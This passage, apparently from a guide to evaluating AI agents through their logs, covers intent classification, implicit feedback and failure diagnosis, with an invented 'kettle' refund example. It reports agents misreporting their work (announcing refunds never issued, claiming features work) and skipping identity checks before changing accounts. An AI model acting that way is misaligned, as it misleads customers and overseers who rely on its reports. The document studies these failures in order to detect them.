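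Users may interrupt an agent even when its work is mostly sound. Claude Code can draw up a plan and then call a tool that ends the planning stage. This tool accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Developers evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code. Some of those plans were surely bad, but a careful supervisor would also stop the agent at that point to make one adjustment to a decent plan.

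Baumann and colleagues measured reversals by checking whether each line the agent wrote was still there when the developer committed the code (saved it to the project's history). About 59% of the lines survived, and users had deleted about 30%. A manual check of 100 deletions found that 92 were real, meaning the deleted code did not reappear in any form.

Deleted code is better evidence of rejection than surviving code is of quality. When the agent wrote almost all of the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% when the developer wrote some of it too. But the commits written almost entirely by the agent also introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line, according to an automatic scanner. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may mean that the code suited the developers better or that they checked it less.

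The dataset also leaves out some of the worst sessions, because the log never reaches the public project if a developer abandons the agent's work entirely. A language model gave the sessions in the dataset an average success score of 73 out of 100. If the missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the true average would be about 59.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. It counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 such episodes, but a second check by the same model discarded almost half of them. In some of the discarded episodes, the model had disapproved of the agent's behaviour but the developer had not. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and confirmed 93% of those they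 reviewed.

In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. The kettle agent made the same mistake, but here a developer can discover it within minutes by running the code.

It is mostly unknown whether the agent eventually fixed the problem, because the conversation showed a resolution in only 9% of episodes. Of those resolutions, 91% followed an objection from the developer, 3% were the agent's own corrections, and nearly 6% were takeovers, where the developer took over the work. A takeover is the closest equivalent in coding to a customer asking for a human. Tang and colleagues think the true share of takeovers is higher, because developers who press "undo" or repair the code themselves leave no message. Takeovers were most common, at 13%, where the agent had done more than the developer asked, probably because undoing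 extra work is easier than describing what to remove.

A shop would see part of this in its own systems. If an employee takes over a chat and issues the refund by hand, its systems record both the transfer and the payment. But the number of transfers also depends on how easily customers can reach an employee, so a shop that hides the button for human help will have fewer transfers even if its agent is no better.

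### Why silence is not a negative judgement

Most implicit signals record only one side of users' opinions. A company may log that a user copied an answer, but there is no event for deciding that the answer wasn't worth copying. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express this as

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to react to answers of this kind. The log contains only Y, which is 1 when both are 1. When Y is 0, the user may not have liked the answer, or may have liked it but not reacted. The missing-negative problem is that the log has confirmed positives and unknowns but no confirmed negatives.

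Suppose the shop treats "thank you" as its signal. Out of 1,000 customers, 800 are satisfied, and 30% of those thank the agent. The log then contains 240 thanks and 760 silent customers. If the shop counted silence as failure, it would report a failure rate of 76%, when the true rate is 20%. The share of silent customers who are satisfied is

q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

where q is the share of all customers who are satisfied and t is the chance that a satisfied customer says thanks. Here it is 560 out of 760, or 74%. But the shop would also see 240 thanks if only 400 customers were satisfied and 60% of them were polite enough to say so. In that case, just 21% of the silent customers would be satisfied. As with ratings, the log alone cannot distinguish the two situations.

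The chance of a reaction also varies with the request. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy factual answers into their documents but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. Their method trains one model to estimate whether the user was satisfied and another to estimate whether the user would react, then uses both to divide the silent cases into likely positives and likely negatives. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct, which is a large assumption. Their tests used artificial reactions generated from datasets with known ratings, so they don't show how well the method works with real users.

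Counting silence as success is just as risky. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no open sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed, so a company that looked only for clear complaints would have found 12% of the failures. The most common type was "the walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. The kettle run is an example of another common type, "the confidence trap", in which the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it.

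The 79% figure needs qualification. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to react in writing. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. The labels also come from a language model, and although a second model usually agreed with them, two models can share mistakes. Potts and Sudhof report that failures remain mostly invisible with newer models, which failed in under 10% of cases, compared with about 42% for the old ones. But they tested this by having the new models answer old single messages, and no user read those answers or had a chance to complain about them.

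Even leaving, the most common reaction, can mean different things. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used the BlenderBot 3 conversations to test the assumption that a message is good if the user replies to it. The researchers trained a program to predict replies and used it to choose among 20 candidate messages. People did not prefer the chosen messages to the original chatbot's, and the share with controversial content rose from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because provocative messages get more replies. When the program instead chose messages likely to get joyful replies of at least five words, the controversial share fell to 8.5% and people liked the messages better. The assumption would be even worse for a refund agent, since a customer whose problem is solved has good reason to leave.

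Companies could also try to learn more by watching silent users more closely. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid participants and used their webcams to track where they looked. These data raised accuracy from 55% to 64% for a model that predicts users' preferences. The gain is modest for so much surveillance, and few customers would turn on a camera to ask a routine question about a product.

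An easier option is for the shop to search for customers who write again about the same order within two weeks, and link each new conversation to the old run by order number. Some of these customers will only be asking about a slow bank transfer. The payment company's records can confirm such a transfer, but they would contain none for order 7316.

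## How is a user's intent detected, and what failures does it expose?

In the kettle run, the shop's software labelled the customer's intent `cancel_and_refund` before the agent started, so the label doesn't depend on how the customer reacted. Analysts can use labels like this to group thousands of runs and see whether the agent's failures are spread across all kinds of request or concentrated in one.

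### Three meanings of "intent"

Intent here means what the user wants done. People who work with agent logs also use the word for whether a user means harm and for what the agent is trying to do, but the label in the kettle run doesn't cover either of those meanings.

Companies look for harmful intent with separate safety classifiers, which rely only on the user's words. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations in bulk, and compares the company's safety classifiers with a language model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues add that their system cannot establish for certain why a user made a request. At the shop,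 "My parcel never arrived" reads the same whether it comes from an honest customer or a fraudster.

The label can't show the agent's goal either, because the software assigns it before the agent acts. It would still have been `cancel_and_refund` if the agent had then ordered a second kettle. Finding such a mismatch requires comparing the request with the agent's plan. *AgentRx* (2026), which diagnoses failed runs, has a category for this called "Intent Plan Misalignment". Even the actions that ran may not match the model's calls, because software between the model and the tool can change them. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real coding sessions and found that Claude Code's command tool altered 12% of those containing code, special characters or long text.

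### Choosing from a fixed list

The shop's classifier chooses from a fixed list of intents. An engineer collects example messages for each intent and trains a model on them. For every new message, the model calculates a score s for each of the n intents and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(n))]

The software picks the intent with the highest probability and logs that probability as the classifier's confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, say 0.7, the software treats the message as out of scope, meaning it fits none of the listed intents. The agent can then ask a question or call an employee.

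If a customer asks whether the shop repairs kettles, `return_item` might rank first with a probability of only 0.5, and the threshold would catch the message. But the formula only compares the listed intents with one another. If a customer asks for a refund on a theatre ticket from another company, `cancel_and_refund` may score far higher than every other listed intent, so the confidence will be high even though the shop can do nothing.

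Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how well classifiers recognize out-of-scope requests, which match none of the intents they support. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents, from bank transfers to jokes, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests such as "how are my sports teams doing". BERT, an early language model, chose the right intent for about 96% of the in-scope requests. When its low-confidence predictions were treated as out of scope, it recognized only 52% of the out-of-scope requests. When it was trained with out-of-scope examples as a 151st class, it recognized 40%. Adding a separate first stage that only decided whether a request was in scope gave at most 53% with any model. The best result in the study was 66%, from a different model trained with extra out-of-scope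 examples.

Out-of-scope requests are hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues gave crowdworkers prompts designed to produce them, only about 69% of the results were out of scope. They cared more about missed cases than false alarms because a false alarm makes the user try again, but a missed out-of-scope request gets a completely wrong response. Six years later, *DROID* (2025) still described confidence thresholds as brittle.

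### Applying written definitions

A large language model can classify messages by intent without training examples if its prompt lists the intents with a short definition of each. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in which a model assigns one of seven labels to each message. The model also rewrites the message as a search query and can signal that an employee should take over.

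*AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's office assistant, gives "give me 10 more" as an example of a message that makes no sense alone. The study therefore classified one randomly chosen message from each conversation but showed the model three others as context.

A language model can also write the taxonomy. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. A model first summarizes each conversation in about 20 words. It drafts a taxonomy from a batch of 200 summaries, then tests the draft on further batches and revises it each time. Once the taxonomy is final, a model labels a larger sample, and those labels are used to train a small classifier that needs little compute and can handle all the traffic.

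Fewer than 0.5% of Copilot conversations were labeled "Other", so the taxonomy covered nearly everything. That doesn't make the labels correct, since vague categories would also cover nearly everything. When people sorted 400 conversations into ten intents, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55). They agreed more often on the subject (0.62), even though there were 25 subjects. GPT-4 matched the people's consensus on intent in 65.5% of cases, and the small classifier matched it in up to 65.8%. Because people disagreed this much, a score close to 100% would be an unrealistic expectation for a model.

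A model that both writes and applies a taxonomy could also repeat its own misunderstandings. *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* warns of such a feedback loop and has human experts check the taxonomy before anyone uses it.

More recent results vary widely with the list of intents. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small models that companies can run themselves. On a dataset with seven intents, 32 of the models scored above 80%. On a dataset of messages to a fantasy cricket company, which had 53 intents, the best model scored 53.7%. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, received a list of labels but no training examples, and had to reproduce the label's wording. The figures therefore probably understate what a large model can do when given good definitions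 of the intents.

On one dataset of requests to voice assistants, the most common error for 21 of the 41 models was confusing "play music" with "music query". When models from so many developers make the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the labels. The shop's labels `cancel_and_refund` and `return_item` are a similar pair. The kettle customer asked for a cancellation but needed a return because the kettle had shipped, which the classifier could not have known from the message.

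### Discovering intents that nobody listed

Clustering does not need a predefined list of intents. Clio, for example, has a model summarize what each conversation is about, then converts the summary into an embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups nearby embeddings into k clusters. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description, and further rounds arrange the clusters into a hierarchy. The shop might discover a cluster called "asks for a refund to a different card" that no employee had thought of.

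Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Real conversations, however, usually have no known correct grouping to compare against. Clio's privacy settings also discard clusters with too few users, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

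The number of intents clustering finds depends heavily on the method. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) ran several methods on 5,500 messages from CLINC150. Two older methods found 14 and 766 clusters, while their own, in which a team of AI agents proposes, merges and checks categories, found 177. When they told it roughly how many to look for, it found 151 and grouped 93% of the messages correctly, up from 80%. So even a good method benefits from having a person decide how fine the categories should be. That decision has no single right answer. For example, another of their datasets has 2,974 messages, which its creators sorted into 60 intents and also into 18 broader domains.

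### One rare intent with most of the failures

Suppose the shop has labelled 10,000 runs and found out which ones failed, for instance by checking them against the payment company's records. All numbers are invented.

| Intent | Runs | Average confidence | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `track_order` | 5,600 | 0.97 | 56 | 1% |
| `return_item` | 2,500 | 0.93 | 50 | 2% |
| `cancel_and_refund` | 1,200 | 0.94 | 36 | 3% |
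| `refund_to_new_card` | 300 | 0.96 | 240 | 80% |
| Out of scope | 400 | 0.52 | 20 | 5% |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 402 | 4% |

Overall, 96% of runs succeed, but `refund_to_new_card` accounts for 60% of the failures and only 3% of the runs. Perhaps the shop's payment tool can only refund the original card, and the agent promises a refund to the new card anyway. Fixing this one intent could cut the overall failure rate from 4% to 1.6%. An engineer who read 100 random traces would find only about three with this intent and might not notice the pattern.

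Monitoring companies recommend breaking down users' reactions in the same way. In a talk summarized in ZenML's *Building Reliable AI Agents Through Production Monitoring and Intent Discovery* (2025), the technical head of Raindrop, one of these companies, argued that a company can fix "user frustration" once it knows whether the frustration arises during homework help or questions about prices. Raindrop also counts affected users instead of events, because one angry customer can produce hundreds of complaints.

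The table would look very different with another taxonomy. If the shop had no separate label for new cards, those runs would probably fall under `cancel_and_refund`, which would then have 1,500 runs and a failure rate of 18%. If it also merged that category with `return_item` into a general "refunds" label, the rate would be 8%. Very fine categories may contain too few runs to give a reliable rate. If four of five runs with some intent fail, the rate is also 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

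Classification errors can also hide the problem, because a small error rate in a common intent can greatly distort the failure rate of a rare one. If the classifier mislabeled 5% of the `track_order` messages as `refund_to_new_card`, it would add 280 mostly successful runs to that row and cut its failure rate to about 42%.

The confidence column doesn't reveal the failures, because the classifier was right about what these customers wanted. Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their tests covered many kinds of task, but the same pattern in an intent classifier could let through the hard messages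 that the threshold is meant to stop. If only 700 of 1,000 labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right, 300 errors get past the threshold instead of the expected 100. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that well-calibrated confidence would let a system decide reliably when to ask for clarification or call a person. The shop can check its classifier's calibration by having employees label some messages from each confidence level.

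### From a wrong label to the wrong tool

A wrong label does the most damage when it determines which tools the agent can use. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that searches company registers. A model sorts each question into one of five categories, and the software restricts the agent's tools to match. This prevents wasteful work such as paging through hundreds of records to calculate a sum, but a wrong label could remove the one tool the agent needs. If the shop worked this way and labelled the kettle message `track_order`, the agent might not have had the `cancel_order` tool. It would then appear to have declined to cancel, unless the trace also recorded the label and the list of tools.

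Other systems let the model choose a tool directly, without first labeling the user's intent, which gets harder as the list of tools grows. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) studied a workplace assistant with 110 specialized agents and 584 tools. Three linguists marked the suitable tools for 1,435 real requests. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 42% when choosing from 120 tools and 28% when choosing from all 584. A preliminary search that cut the list to 20 tools raised the score to 44%.

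In a related test with artificial requests, 19% of the model's choices from the full list sent a specific request to a general-purpose agent. The shorter list reduced this to 4%. In a log, this error can make it seem that users prefer the general assistant and don't need the specialized tools.

Users may have found the assistant better than these scores indicate, because a request could have several suitable tools and the model lost points for each one it left out. With the shorter list, 60% of the real requests got at least one suitable tool. The linguists often disagreed about which of several similar tools was best, although they had at least one suitable tool in common for 94% of requests.

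Handing difficult requests to people can also hide routing errors. *RL-ADA* (2026), which trains agents for banks, assigns 78 intents to six tools, with 38 of those intents going to a human. An agent that transferred every customer would therefore be right for almost half of the intents, but it would fail everyone whose request a tool could have handled.

### Changing goals and double requests

A customer may start by asking for a refund and end by ordering a different kettle. If the shop labels only the first message, its log will show a refund request followed by an unexplained purchase. ZenML's summary distinguishes the intent of a single message, such as correcting an earlier answer, from the intent of a whole conversation, such as building a web page. A log that records both can show when the goal changed and whether the agent adjusted to it.

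*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice such changes, using 2,835 task sequences in which a user's goal shifts midway. On airline bookings, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the shifts and a Gemini model from 48.6%. Both models are now old, and the researchers planned the shifts in advance. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) criticizes such tests because a real user may change goals in response to what the agent does, without saying so. For example, a customer who learns that a refund takes three weeks may decide to ask for a replacement. Since Microsoft found that Copilot users often switch topics after a mistake, an engineer should read the message just before a change of goal to see whether the agent caused it.

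A message can also contain two goals. The kettle customer wanted a cancellation and a refund, and the shop has one label for both. If it had separate labels and allowed only one per message, the software might record the cancellation and leave out the refund. The agent could then cancel the order, never send the money, and still look successful in a report on cancellations.

Allowing several labels only partly solves this. When Wan and colleagues asked for every intent that applied to a conversation, GPT-4's labels exactly matched the human consensus in only 32% of cases, mostly because it added labels that people considered unnecessary. At the shop, each unnecessary label could make the agent appear to have ignored a request that the customer never made.

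There is little evidence about how well classifiers handle double requests in practice, and companies rarely publish the logs that would provide it. All the datasets that Ganesh and colleagues used have one label per message. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested mixed requests, but it built them by combining mathematics and programming in different proportions, and it acknowledges that real requests are messier.

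### Changes in demand, real and apparent

A rise in out-of-scope messages is often the earliest sign that customers want something the agent cannot do. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards but adds no intent for them, and the true share of out-of-scope messages rises from 5% to 15%. If the classifier detects 60% of these messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the share in the log rises from 4.9% to 10.7%, slightly more than doubling when the true share has tripled. The undetected messages, now 6% of the total, are assigned to other intents and may raise those intents' failure rates. An engineer who clusters the flagged messages would soon find the requests for gift cards.

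The shop then adds a `gift_card` label. The next day, the count of out-of-scope messages drops and the count of gift card requests jumps from zero to several hundred, although customers are asking for the same things as the day before. A chart spanning the change would show a sudden rise in demand that didn't happen.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that clusters the steps of agent runs and avoids this confusion by numbering taxonomy versions separately from data versions. Nobody can edit a published taxonomy, only replace it with a new version, which an analyst can then apply to old runs. The shop could do the same and relabel the previous months before drawing the chart. Keeping the old taxonomy forever would also make the numbers comparable, but Dar warns that old categories may fit new behaviour badly.

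The log should record the version of the model that assigned the intent labels, as well as the version of the agent's own model, because an updated labeling model may sort the same messages differently under the same taxonomy.

### Correct labels and failed tasks

The agent may still do the wrong thing after the software has labelled a message correctly. In *Route Before Response*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens, using 200 artificial requests modelled on real ones at a financial institution. To get a request right, a system had to choose the correct service and the correct investment fund or account, and decide whether to proceed, ask for clarification, postpone, call a person or refuse.

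A language model that didn't have the institution's rules chose the correct service in 94% of cases but got the whole decision right in only 41%. Of the 126 requests it should have stopped, it let 96 through. In one example, two customers send identical requests but only one has permission for the operation, so no analysis of the message could tell the two cases apart.

The model unsurprisingly broke rules it had not been given. When Cao and colleagues included the rules in the prompt, the same model got 95.5% of the decisions right. When ordinary software applied the rules after the model had chosen the service, 97.5% were right, but a difference that small could be due to chance. For someone reading a log, the more useful finding is that the system without the rules had 94% intent accuracy even though most of its decisions were wrong.

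Cao and colleagues' system records the model's choice, the rule that decided the case, the outcome of the check on the fund or account, and the final decision. An engineer can then see whether a failure began with the label or came later. At the shop, a similar record could show that the agent had responded to a `track_order` request by cancelling the order. A simple search for labels followed by tools that don't match them would find such runs, though in some of them the customer would have changed their mind.

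A separate label is needed for whether the agent did what the user wanted. *Improve AI agent quality with Bits Evals*, by Hoover and Bevilacqua-Linn, describes a Datadog tool that assigns this label as yes, partial or no and gives a one-sentence reason. The tool uses traces and, where available, records of what users did on the website. It should label the kettle run "no".

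## How do tool calls and sub-tasks show where a run went wrong?

A verdict of "no" shows that the kettle run failed, but not where. To find the fault, an engineer has to compare the agent's tool calls with the customer's request, the tools' results and the final message.

### A rule for the kettle run

The agent announced a refund that it had never requested. A program can search any trace for the same fault:

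```
IF   the final answer announces a refund for an order
AND  no earlier step is a successful refund call for that order
THEN flag the run
```

Span 7 of the kettle run meets the first condition, and no span contains a refund call, so the rule flags the run. Checking the second condition takes only the names, arguments and results of the tool calls. A keyword search for "refund" would also match "I can't refund this order", so checking the first condition takes a language model, which will sometimes be wrong.

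The rule would miss many other failures. If the agent had refunded $640 for the $64 kettle, the program would find a successful call and pass the run, unless the rule also compared the amounts. The program would also pass an agent that wrote "Everything is taken care of" without paying, and one that paid a refund the shop's policy forbids. It also can't catch a payment that the bank rejects the next day, after the trace has ended.

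It would also flag some honest answers. An employee may have refunded the order that morning, or the cancellation tool may start a refund automatically. The agent may also have promised the money only if the customer returns the kettle. An engineer has to rule out these possibilities before calling the answer false.

The diagnostic system in *AgentRx* writes such checks itself. When a retail agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, the system wrote a check that counted the options in the tool's result, and the count wasn't 11.

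### Eight signatures of failure

Several patterns recur in the traces of failed runs. In one, the agent makes a claim that no tool call supports. Each pattern has at least one innocent explanation.

| Signature | Fields that reveal it | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Tool name, intent label, list of available tools | The customer changed their mind, or the right tool was not on the list |
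| Wrong arguments | Arguments, customer's message, earlier results | The value came from the customer's profile or an earlier conversation |
| Ignored error | Tool result, next model call, final answer | A retry succeeded, or the agent got the information elsewhere |
| Repeated loop | Tool names, arguments and results of successive calls | The agent was waiting for a slow process or reading a list page by page |
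| Skipped confirmation | Customer's messages, approval entries, time of the action | The customer had already agreed, or the rule didn't apply |
| Information lost at a handover | Sender's context, text of the handover, receiver's calls | The receiver could look the information up, or had no right to see it |
| Early stop | Reason for stopping, step limit, unfinished sub-tasks | The task was impossible, or the customer withdrew the request |
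| Claim without a supporting call | Final answer, tool names, results | An employee or an earlier run did it, or the log is incomplete |

In the kettle run, the agent ignored the failed cancellation and then announced a refund. That produced two of these signatures, so an engineer who counted signatures would count one mistake twice.

Information lost in a handover is hard to notice because the receiving agent's record can look correct. Suppose a customer orders two lamps and writes that one arrived broken. The main agent hands the case to a subagent with the instruction "refund the lamp order", and the subagent refunds both. The subagent chose the right tool, passed valid arguments and followed its instruction. Someone can find the fault only by comparing the handover text with the customer's message.

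The customer may also be the source of wrong arguments in a tool call. *AgentRx* sorts failures into nine causes. In 39 failed runs of a retail agent, the most common cause (a third of the runs) was that the agent lacked information it needed to complete the task. Whether the agent is at fault depends on whether it could have asked for that information. To separate similar causes, *AgentRx* has a judge answer yes/no questions. Before labeling a tool call invalid, for example, the judge must confirm that the tool reported malformed input and that the main problem wasn't a lost connection or a blocked login.

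Some of these signatures also appear in MAST, a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. MAST groups these failures into flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular frameworks with the help of six expert annotators. According to the paper's conference version, the list comes from a close reading of 150 traces, with high agreement between annotators (kappa 0.88). The accompanying dataset has grown to more than 1,600 annotated traces.

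MAST's definitions include some of the necessary exclusions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) summarizes MAST's step repetition as repeating earlier steps "without progress", so reading page two of a list after page one wouldn't count. But MAST's categories are far from complete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 random failures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and judged that 39 fit no MAST category. Many failures arise when developers connect and maintain these systems, while MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

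### Turning an agent's instructions into rules

A company's instructions to its agent usually contain many more rules than an engineer would think of writing as checks. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that extracts these rules and checks traces against them. It works in three stages:

1. AgentPex converts the trace to a standard form with three parts: the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and the messages and tool calls in order.
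2. A language model extracts rules from the instructions and tool descriptions. They cover what the agent may write, the order of its actions, forbidden sequences of tools, and permitted arguments. The model may extract only rules that the text states explicitly. From the customer's task, it also predicts a plan and, where it knows the starting data, the correct final state.
3. LLM judges compare the trace with each group of rules and give scores from 0 to 100.

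AgentPex then combines the scores:

final score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

The critical scores include those for the agent's messages and the predicted plan. A run with a critical score of 20 can get at most 20 overall.

In one test run, an airline customer with seven reservations wanted to cancel two that conflicted with others. The agent cancelled both, and the benchmark gave it full marks because the database ended in the correct state. AgentPex gave it 85. The agent had repeatedly written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It had also commented that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and had not looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Skipping that check could matter a great deal if a cancellation failed silently. But the check came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted and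 the agent never saw, so skipping it broke no instruction and was careless at worst.

Sharma and colleagues tested the tool on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The traces covered airline, retail and telecom tasks and came from three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (140 traces), GPT-4.1 (144) and o4-mini (140). GPT-5 mini extracted the rules and judged the traces.

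Of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect outcome, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Most violations in Claude's traces (449 of 723) consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind. Other violations were more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without first checking the customer's identity, which neither of the other models did. Claude skipped verification most often, in 30 cases. In 11 instances, an agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool its instructions required. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, so checking the outcome would not reveal that the agent had skipped the tool.

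Sharma and colleagues also note that the three models had similar outcome scores but broke different rules. The similar scores are weak evidence because the researchers selected the traces so that about 35% would be successes. The differences in rule violations are more useful to a company choosing a model, since a bank might tolerate chatty messages but not a skipped identity check.

The reliability of the flags is less certain. People checked 13 of them and found no false alarms, but a false-alarm rate of one in five is still plausible with so small a sample. AgentPex was also mediocre at detecting failed tasks. When Sharma and colleagues treated a score below 65 for the agent's messages as a warning, it caught 48% of the runs that ended in the wrong state. Checking rules and checking outcomes therefore find partly different failures, so a company needs to do both.

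At about two cents per trace, AgentPex would cost the shop $190 a day for 10,000 runs. It might not catch the kettle error through an explicit rule, because version 12 of the prompt may not include the rule that a refund needs a payment first. But the predicted plan would probably include a refund call, so a run without that call would get a lower score. One mistake can also lower several scores, because the model may put the same instruction in two groups of rules.

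### Checking each stage separately

Another approach is to divide the run into stages and score each one. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten modules. Seven cover capability. They check whether the user's instruction reached the model unaltered and whether the tool's result was correct, and they assess the plan, memory, choice of tool, tool arguments and the model's safety reasoning. The other three check whether the answer is faithful to the tool results, whether the agent resisted attacks, and whether it took unnecessary steps. A further component uses the ten scores to identify a primary cause of failure and any secondary ones.

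Separating correctness from faithfulness helps the shop work out what to fix when a customer gets a false answer. If the order system wrongly returns "packing" and the agent repeats this to the customer, the tool is at fault and the database needs repair. If the tool correctly returns "already shipped" but the agent writes "All done", the agent is at fault and needs to be changed.

AgentAudit can judge a tool's result only if it has the correct answer. The designers of a simulated test can store that answer in advance, but the shop would have to get it from the warehouse's records. The test of AgentAudit was also small: each of five models attempted nine tasks once. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own, which received the highest average score.

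Some of AgentAudit's labels look wrong. "Unsafe compliance" is supposed to mean that an agent understood a malicious instruction and obeyed it, but AgentAudit gave this label to both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on a trip-planning task meant as a harmless control. Nag and colleagues don't report how often the causes it names were correct, so an engineer should treat them as suggestions.

### Where a failure appears and where it began

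The false statement in the kettle run is in span 7, but its cause could lie earlier. The model may have misread "already shipped". The tool's reply may have been too terse, since it didn't mention the refund. Or the prompt may have required the sentence, in which case the cause isn't in any step of the run.

Automated diagnosis often mistakes a visible symptom for the cause of a failure. In one run from *AgentRx*, the agent that coordinated the others wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned its next steps on that basis. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request, and the agent gave an unsupported final answer. The diagnostic system attributed the failure to the safety filter instead of the earlier assumption about the PDF.

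The opposite mistake is to blame the first thing that went wrong. In another run, a web-browsing agent could not open some documents, and human annotators marked this failure, at step 3, as the decisive error. But the system recovered by passing the job to an agent that handles files. *AgentRx* concludes that the run could no longer recover only after step 33, when the second agent tried to read a file at a path that didn't exist.

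The annotation of step 3 comes from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built to test automated diagnosis. Their definition of a decisive error is a comparison between two runs. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An error at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The steps before the corrected step t stay the same, and the later steps adapt to the correction. If several errors qualify as the cause, the earliest one counts. *AgentRx* instead looks for the first failure from which the run never recovers.

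To apply the formula to the kettle run, we have to decide what counts as success. If success means a cancelled order, perhaps no correction by the agent would have helped, because the parcel had probably already left. In that case, the run has no decisive error. If success means a true answer with instructions for returning the kettle, correcting span 7 is enough, so span 7 is the decisive error. But if the prompt dictated the false sentence in that span, the shop should fix the prompt.

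People also disagree about what caused a failure. The three annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators all chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such disagreement can be reasonable, since annotators may have different ideas of how the agent should have approached the task. A benchmark that accepts only one step per run as the point of failure doesn't record this disagreement.

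### How well do models find the faulty step?

Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files or calculations. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of diagnosing these failures with a language model. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error.

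With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most accurately, at 53.5%. Reading step by step was best at identifying the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing, averaged in the same way. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods.

The results were more useful when Zhang and colleagues accepted less precise answers. On logs from one carefully built system, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which of the system's agents caused the most failures overall. An engineer might therefore learn which agent to improve first, even though the diagnosis of any single run is unreliable.

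*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets the harder task of finding every error in a trace and naming its type. Its 148 traces follow the OpenTelemetry standard and come from agents that searched the web or repaired software. Four annotators with debugging experience found 841 errors. The researchers added restrictions to the software agent's instructions to provoke mistakes, so the number of errors per trace is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

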